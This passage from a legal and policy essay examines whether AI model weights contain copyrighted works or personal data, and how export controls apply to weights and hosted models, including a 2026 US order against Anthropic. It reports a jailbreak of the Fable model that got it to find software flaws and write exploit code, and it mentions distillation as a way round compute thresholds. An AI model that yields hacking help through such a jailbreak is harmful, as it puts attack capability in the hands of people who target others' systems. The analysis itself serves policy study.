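GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had the kind of evidence that Getty lacked. It showed the Munich court that simple prompts repeatedly made ChatGPT produce identical or nearly identical copies of song lyrics. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* says the case covered two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and lyrics by nine German authors.

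The Munich court inferred from these outputs that the model's weights contained the song lyrics. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the model to produce by chance, and that the prompts hadn't supplied them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court as saying the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied". The judges saw no need to decide how memorisation works in detail. EU law lets authors control reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court held that probability values are one such form. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a similar view from Cooper and Grimmelmann, who hold that a model has memorised a work if queries can reconstruct a near-exact copy, whether or not the user intended it.

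The court held OpenAI liable for damages and ordered it to stop using the lyrics in this way and to disclose information about its use of them. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber extended its reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. The case concerned a music generator and six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". This time GEMA's claim was about the music, not the lyrics. GEMA gave the model the lyrics, the title and a style, but nothing about the melody, and the model produced recognisable versions of the originals. Suno argued that GEMA, which had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, had provoked the result. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, and that one matching output per song was enough.

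That seems mostly right. A melody that wasn't in the prompt must have another source, and one success in 176 tries is well above the threshold of one in a thousand that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used for books. But each try is another chance for a coincidental match, which seems more likely with a short pop tune than with 50 exact tokens of prose. The court refused to hear an independent expert on this point because Suno had offered no other explanation for the match.

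Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that the weights held six songs, and that models tend to memorise works that appear often in the training data. It added that the copy did not have to be complete. In the OpenAI case the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but now it held that the test is which parts of a work the model has taken over, not how much of it. The judges compared the weights to a JPEG file, whose information is scattered, and to an MP3, which leaves out what people can't hear. Suno can appeal against this ruling too.

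Critics of the Munich approach often stress that weights are unreadable. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that nobody can open a model and read a song in it. The objection is weak because nobody can read a song in an encrypted file without the right program and key either. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, complains that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as infringement, but GEMA had actually obtained the lyrics with simple prompts.

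A better objection is that nobody can identify a particular work within the parameters. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, attributes this objection to Leistner and Antoine, but describes it as a minority position and says most scholars regard memorisation as reproduction. The objection may matter more for remedies than for liability, because a court can find that a model contains "Daddy Cool" without knowing where, but will have trouble ordering anyone to delete the part that contains it.

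### Why the two courts disagree less than they seem to

Both courts seem to agree that weights containing only learned patterns are not copies of the works used in training. The Munich judges accept that learning statistical patterns from works is different from taking over the works themselves, and Getty's case would have given them no memorised photograph to consider. The English judge had no evidence like GEMA's. If she had, she would have had to decide whether weights that reliably produce a lyric "store" it by electronic means, and her reasoning doesn't rule out that they do.

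Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* also stresses how much the evidence on prompting differed. It adds that UK and German law define reproduction differently, so some of the disagreement may be about law rather than evidence. Getty's claim also depended on a British provision about imported articles, whereas GEMA relied directly on the right to control reproduction. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* suggests that even the UK court's finding that an article can be intangible departs from EU copyright principles.

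US law may end up close to the Munich position. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, but an unsatisfying one. The Munich court applied US law to Suno's training in the United States but did not decide whether the weights counted as copies under that law.

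A case before the EU's highest court might have settled the matter for Europe. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot used in its answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, discusses the trained model only in a part on training (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). He calls that part hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and he adds that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The questions he considers relevant concern articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, which needn't be in the weights. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but if they follow his advice, they won't rule on weights in this case.

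### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises the same problem for a much larger group of people. It covers the storage of information about identifiable individuals. If the weights of Apertus contain such information, a company that downloads the file is storing personal data, and those people may be able to demand to see their data or have it erased.

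In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that model weights contain no personal data. Weights record how tokens relate to one another, and in the commissioner's view those relationships don't refer to any particular person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. People keep their rights over prompts and outputs. The commissioner knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but thought such attacks might take too much effort to count in law.

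The argument about tokens looks weaker now that researchers have extracted nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from a model, because that book was also converted to tokens for training.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach in its Opinion 28/2024, declining to say that weights always or never contain personal data. A regulator may treat a model as anonymous only if satisfied that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries could produce such data, even by accident. The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

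Under the board's approach, the answer depends on who can access the model. A model might pass the board's test while only a company's staff can use it, then fail once anyone can download it, even though its weights haven't changed. A new attack could also make an unchanged model fail, as the fine-tuning experiments on novels suggest. The board's approach is harder to apply than Hamburg's, but it fits the technical evidence much better.

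If a model still holds personal data, the board also expects a company deploying it to check to some extent whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. The Hamburg paper would make this check unnecessary.

In July 2025 the French authority, CNIL, built on the opinion with guidance that developers should try to extract personal data from their own models and document the results. Two later developments, however, could narrow what counts as personal data. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that data which one organisation can link to individuals isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't make the link. The case wasn't about AI, but it suggests that the same weights might be personal data for one holder and not for another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

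### Applying the tests to an ability that copies no document

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model finds a flaw that testers planted in a program last week. The English judge's test is whether the weights have ever stored a copy of a work, and here there was no work to copy. The ability to find the flaw is one of the learned "patterns and features" that she contrasted with a copy.

The Munich test gives the same result, because a court applying it needs an original to compare with the output. But part of the Munich reasoning still applies. If neither chance nor the prompt explains how the model found the flaw, the explanation must lie in the model. That is good evidence that the weights give the model a dangerous ability, but it doesn't make the ability a copy of anything. If a statute banned weights "containing" hazardous information, a prosecutor would have to argue that an ability is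 a kind of information, and neither court's reasoning would help much.

A weapons manual that the model could recite would be easier to deal with under the Munich test, but the test's emphasis on simple prompts could still cause trouble. That emphasis makes sense in copyright, where the concern is that ordinary users will get songs without paying for them. The Munich court suggested that the provider may not be directly responsible for a song that appears only after suggestive prompting. But someone who wants a weapons manual will try scrambled prompts and, if the weights are available, fine-tuning. A safety rule that copied the court's distinction would excuse providers in these cases, which matter most for safety.

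The European Data Protection Board's test is more useful here because it already accounts for determined attackers. A drafter could replace "personal data" with "working help with breaking into a network" and ask how likely people are to get such help from the model by means they might reasonably use. A regulator could answer that without knowing whether the model had stored the help or derived it. This would turn a test of what the weights contain into a capability rule.

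The board did not go that far. Its test for anonymity concerns people whose data was used in training. If a model infers from a stranger's posts that she is ill, the output is personal data, even though the weights may never have contained anything about her. Hamburg's focus on outputs fits this case better.

The High Court judge in Getty also considered how Stable Diffusion had reached British users, in case a higher court rejected her main conclusion. She found that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counted as importing an article, and that there might have been millions of such downloads. Using the model through DreamStudio, Stability's hosted service, did not count as an import, because the servers were abroad and users never received a copy. On that reasoning, a legislature could control weights as goods that cross a border without deciding what they contain, but the rule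 would not cover people who send prompts to the same model on a foreign server.

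## Putting weights on an export control list

Export control law has long treated intangible things, such as a blueprint sent by email, as goods that cross a border. A government can control weights this way by adding them to its existing list, as the United States did in January 2025. Officials stopped enforcing the rule before any exporter had to comply with it, but the text is still worth studying because its drafters had to settle most of the questions that listing weights raises.

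### How a listing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List. An exporter first checks whether an item falls under the Export Administration Regulations, then looks for it on the list. The entry gives a reason for control, which together with the destination determines whether the exporter needs a licence. Some transfers qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS often starts from a published presumption of approval or denial.

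The January 2025 rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 for weights. BIS (2025) described this as a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. The rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send listed weights anywhere in the world. BIS would refuse a licence by default if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners included Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but not Switzerland, Poland, Israel or India.

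### Software or technology?

In the number 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software has the letter D. In US export law, software means programs, sequences of instructions a computer can carry out. Technology means information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The program that steers a lathe is software, and the drawings for building the lathe are technology.

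Weights don't fit either definition well. A typical weights file holds no instructions, so it is hard to call it a program. It is easier to call weights information that someone needs to use a model, which is probably why BIS put them under technology. But nobody learns much by reading weights, as an engineer can by reading drawings. One could also argue that the weights determine what the computer does as much as the code does. BIS avoided some of this argument by making "model weights" a separate defined term, whose definition refers the reader to 4E091.

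The choice of letter matters because of deemed exports. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that people can't readily read, does not. If BIS had listed weights as software, a company could have argued that they resemble object code and that sharing them with a foreign colleague exports nothing. Under the technology heading, a developer in San Francisco who hands the file to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported it to India. (US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.)

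Without an exemption, this would have disrupted the leading American laboratories, which employ many people on visas. The rule therefore exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The exemption didn't cover summer interns, visiting professors, outside safety testers on short contracts, or the staff of an Indian or Swiss company's California office, however long they had worked there. Because it depended on the employer's headquarters and the type of employment, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could access the weights without a licence under this entry, while a Swiss academic visiting for three months would have needed one. That is an odd result for a security rule, although permanent staff are easier to vet and monitor.

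It is also unclear what counts as releasing weights. The deemed-export rule covers inspections and exchanges that reveal technology to someone, which makes sense for a blueprint. It is harder to apply to a researcher who can fine-tune a model through an internal tool but can't see or copy the weights. A rule that borrows this concept should specify which kinds of internal access count as a release.

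### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The entry covered weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, such as single additions or multiplications. People usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. The six is roughly how many operations training takes per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four.

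For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, such as the first Apertus 70B, the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24. That is about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. The two trillion further tokens used to train Apertus 1.5 raise the total to about 7.1 × 10^24. To reach 10^26 with 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters, all used for every token. A 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 240 trillion tokens.

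A developer can make this calculation before training starts, and an auditor can check it against records of chip use. By contrast, the result of a hacking test depends on who runs it and how hard they try.

The threshold could also move. A note to the entry exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. The drafters evidently saw little point in controlling a closed model when foreigners could download an equally good one. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt.

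The note doesn't quite do this, because it compares models by ability but grants the exemption by compute. Suppose a company publishes an excellent model that took only 10^25 operations to train, and a rival has a weaker closed model that took 2 × 10^26. Read literally, the note would still require a licence for the weaker model because it took far more operations to train, even though anyone could download the better one. The note also calls for an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one place and an "average" in another, which could produce different rankings. A drafter who wants this kind of exemption would do better to base it on a direct comparison of the models' abilities.

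### Who could hold the file, and where

Companies from the partner countries could receive listed weights without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. A Japanese company could receive weights under it at its offices in Japan or Brazil, but not in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Eligibility depended on where the company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Tokyo did not qualify.

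The exception came with conditions on storage. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's usual standards for unclassified data held in the cloud, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access, with extra checks for people who had worked for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

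One condition, tailored to weights, required operators to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that could reach the weights. If someone could extract them through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one that accepts prompts and returns answers. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2.2 TB. Copying that in six months requires only about 140 kilobytes a second, which a busy chatbot service could easily exceed with ordinary replies. So the rate limit alone can't protect the file, and the operator also has to make sure that the data leaving is text and not weights.

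BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States. US law already covered some foreign goods made in plants that use American equipment, and the January 2025 rule extended this by treating a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product. If the data centre's advanced chips fell under US export rules, so did any listed weights trained there. Those weights remained covered after fine-tuning or quantising. The rule did not mention distillation, but a student model trained from scratch would presumably have counted as a new model, with its own, much smaller count of training operations.

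If the Swiss institutions behind Apertus had used such chips to train a closed model above the threshold, they could have sent the weights to a German company under the exception, provided the company met the storage conditions. But they would have needed an American licence to give the same weights to another Swiss university, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. Neither the licence requirement nor the storage conditions would have applied if they had published the weights.

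The rule mostly did not cover hosted access. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres stated that they did not prohibit offering access to a model over the internet. They would prohibit it only if the US government imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. A user abroad who obtained a radar schematic from a hosted model would not have received any listed weights. However, the rule warned cloud companies that helping a customer from a non-partner country train a listed model created a substantial risk of an illegal export, because the customer could easily send the weights home.

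### A control on transfer ends where publication begins

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes most published technology and software. Unclassified material counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It is then no longer subject to the regulations, so the control list does not apply to it. This is why 4E091 covered only closed models. The drafters also stated in their data-centre guidelines that nothing there applied to or prevented the "intentional publication" of weights.

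As a result, a company that needed a licence to email its weights to one laboratory in São Paulo could have posted them publicly without one. The reason is that a licence for sending a file to Brazil accomplishes nothing once the file is on a public website. But a transfer control then stops a developer from sharing weights with a few vetted partners while still allowing it to publish them, which is the most dangerous way to share them. It also gives a developer that wants foreign partners some incentive to publish.

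The exclusion may not cover weights that people can download but are forbidden to pass on, because a developer that restricts further dissemination may not have published them in the legal sense. An acceptable-use policy like the one for Apertus is less of a problem if it restricts what people do with the model rather than whom they give it to. Section 734.7 also has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make key firearm parts. The firearm exception is the closer precedent because those files, like weights, are meant for machines to use rather than for people to read. BIS could have tried to write a similar exception for weights but chose not to. Such an exception would have faced a constitutional challenge.

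### The rescission that BIS hasn't completed

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that the Commerce Department was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But an agency normally can't repeal a regulation with a press release. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), former Commerce official Felice Laird called the situation "really scary" and said she would have advised companies to comply with the rules as published.

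Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to review the matter. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office concluded that Commerce had only planned to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and that BIS hadn't submitted it to Congress as the act requires.

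BIS did try to formally rescind the January 2025 rule, at least in part. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The government's published plan had been to rescind only "portions" of the January 2025 rule, so the final rule might not have removed the entry for weights even if BIS had issued it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS had to explain that older limits on selling chips to companies with Chinese headquarters still applied. In a mid-year review, Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS had not formally rescinded the January 2025 rule.

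Entry 4E091 therefore appears to be still in force but unenforced. A company that exports a listed model today relies on a policy of non-enforcement that officials could reverse without writing a new regulation. When the Commerce Department did act against particular models, in June 2026, it sent an order to one company, Anthropic.

### China's proposed controls

China has a similar list, the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). A month later, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Webster noted that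 officials could have stopped the open release of powerful models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 but evidently didn't think the risk was great enough to do so.

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry followed with a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the export of models with more than two trillion parameters. Other entries describe what a technology does. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

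Those entries come closer to the capability framing than anything in 4E091, but they may be harder to apply. A general-purpose model that programs well can probably find software flaws too, and an exporter would need to know whether that makes it a restricted technology. The ministry says most entries have specific technical indicators, which should help if the indicators measure what a model can do.

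A second document, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explains how the controls would work. The main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would therefore be an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. Companies that install a model on their own cloud servers abroad could get automatic licences. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, so a compressed version of a restricted model could seemingly leave China freely, whereas the American rule covered quantised versions.

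The two systems differ most on publication. Like BIS, MOFCOM excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. But a future open release of a restricted model would count as an export, with an automatic licence that the ministry describes as nearly immediate. American export rules have no comparable step. The Chinese arrangement would burden developers little at first, but it would give officials advance notice of releases. If they became worried about open models, they could stop granting licences automatically and block publication.

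The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. But since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must identify the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). There have been no known refusals so far.

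### What compute and size miss

The American and Chinese thresholds both use a number as a proxy for danger, but a model can exceed one and not the other. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The estimate of training operations counts only the parameters in use, while a limit on size presumably counts them all. The table applies both thresholds to two invented models and to two real ones, treated as if their developers had kept them closed.

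| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26 operations? | Above 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Evo 2 (genome model) | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Invented model using all its parameters | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Invented mixture of experts | 2.5 trillion, of which 50 billion per token | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |

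Evo 2 is the most troubling case. Its developers left human viruses out of the training data as a safety measure, yet its training compute was about 46 times below the American threshold. If a company trained a closed model of the same size on those viruses, it could send the weights to Switzerland or India without a licence under 4E091. The company would need a licence for a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and only generated pictures of landscapes, unless that model qualified for the exemption based on published models. Compute thresholds are more likely to work for general-purpose language models, because more training compute usually makes them better at many things at once, including some dangerous ones.

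Even for language models, a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold. Distillation could get around the threshold sooner. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of a listed model's answers would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold. The student wouldn't match its teacher in general, but it might keep the specific skill that worried the regulator.

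Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations would cover the 70-billion-parameter model that helps novices break into networks, but the student model would still be about 100 times below it. The lower threshold would also cover every harmless model of the same size and training, so a company would need a licence to send any of them to a customer in Zurich.

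## Ordering a developer to cut off access: the June 2026 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either version. The company had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Access returned on 1 July.

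Officials were worried about what people could do with the running model, but they acted under a law that governs exports. Nobody had stolen the weights or sent them abroad, so whether that law applied depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting.

### The letter and its legal basis

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader than those.

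*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's main instruction. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

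Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Freifeld and Shepardson confirm in the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick named this risk in the letter. The risk is a good reason to keep a hacking tool from Chinese intelligence, but a weak reason to require a licence for every accountant in Toronto. Officials could reply that a Chinese agent might open an account from Toronto, but an agent who can do that can probably also pose as an American.

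The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used this power before. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off that other departments give on licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be enough for section 744.22, but it doesn't obviously settle what section 4817 requires.

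### A control on the weights

Lutnick's letter covered "models" and did not mention weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the January 2025 rule covered only weights and Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can't have referred to products like Fable.

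The order would have been easier to defend if Lutnick had limited it to weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology item itself. Even then, technology has to be information needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick didn't identify one. He also couldn't comfortably rely on 4E091, the entry for weights, which his department had declined to enforce. BIS has since removed that entry in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

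An order covering only weights would have barely affected the public, because users of a hosted model never receive them. It would have affected foreign employees who work with the files. Rozenshtein warned that these employees might include researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and that over time such a control would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

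### A control on dangerous outputs

Officials worried more specifically that Fable and Mythos would write things that help people attack computers. Rozenshtein suggests that a reply of this kind from the models might count as "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item that export law already covers, such as software for cyberattacks. Nobody would then need to argue about whether the user had received the model, because the user plainly receives the reply.

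Harvard Law Review answers that Lutnick didn't write the order that way. He named two models rather than a class of replies, and did not say which controlled items the replies would help anyone build. The replies he feared did not exist when he sent the letter, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

The theory also covers too little to support the order, because most chatbot requests have nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking every reply to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous replies from the rest. The legal argument therefore depends partly on how badly the safeguards had failed, which the two sides dispute.

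### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order makes most sense if access to the running model is itself the export. That reading covers every foreign user, but it has the weakest legal support, partly because BIS's own earlier statements contradict it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on widely and that were still on the agency's website. As the law firm Wiley summarises the position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that lets foreigners use software on its American server exports nothing, provided they can't download the software and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

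Harvard Law Review makes the argument in more detail. Inside the United States, Anthropic makes a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, which a brief look at an item may not do. By that standard, answering a Fable user's prompt does not release technology or source code.

Commerce would probably reply that foreign laboratories can use those answers for distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and others do this to its models. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so handing it over isn't a release, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat shouldn't count as a release just because its answers could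 be used for distillation.

The analogy is good, but it covers only foreigners inside the United States, since a company that emails object code to Toronto has exported it. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to make the simpler argument that no copy of the model leaves the server.

The distillation argument has problems of its own. The makers of a student model gain some of Fable's abilities, which may be what officials want to protect, but the answers they collect don't reveal its technology the way a blueprint reveals a machine's design. Distillation also takes far more answers than most users would collect by accident, even when 1,000 examples are enough, as they were for some researchers. A regulator worried about distillation could limit bulk querying without cutting off the accountant in Toronto.

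Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the publication exclusion in section 734.7, because so many people were already using the models. This seems risky for Anthropic. It had made access to the models widely available, and if giving access counts as publishing a model, Anthropic would find it harder to deny that giving access also releases the model.

Other federal powers do cover services. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already prohibit providing certain cloud-based services, under a statute that covers "transactions" as well as exports. But that statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's replies. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so officials who wanted to act on a Friday afternoon had no power that clearly applied.

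### The two accounts of the safeguard failure

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable, a way around the model's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but added as another reason that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

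Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It said testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had approved the release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

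*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later, reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and cutting off Fable did little to prevent that harm.

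The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Someone with a better method might later obtain more. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. An official who knew that Fable was the same model behind filters could reasonably be alarmed that a hole in them was found within three days of launch.

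The government's case would be stronger if it had shown its evidence. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency order unless officials had information they have not disclosed.

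### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give Commerce the power it claimed in June. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, and the Senate doesn't appear to have acted on it since.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would add "remote access" to the activities that export law can regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is located. The access counts only if the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then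 require a licence for providing access and penalise companies that provided it without one.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover remote access. The bill is some evidence of this, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. BIS's long-standing position is stronger evidence.

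If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer need to describe a chat as a release of technology. But the bill doesn't say how dangerous a model must be, who should test it or what a developer could do to get a restriction lifted. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned regulations, in classified briefings if necessary, but wouldn't need their approval. The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but doesn't make clear whether the careless person is the foreign user or the company that let the user in. This matters to providers deciding how thoroughly to check their customers' identities.

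The bill probably wouldn't restrict access to an open-weight model running on an American server, because it applies only to items under export jurisdiction and the publication exclusion would usually take such a model outside that jurisdiction.

### The lawsuit and the end of the order

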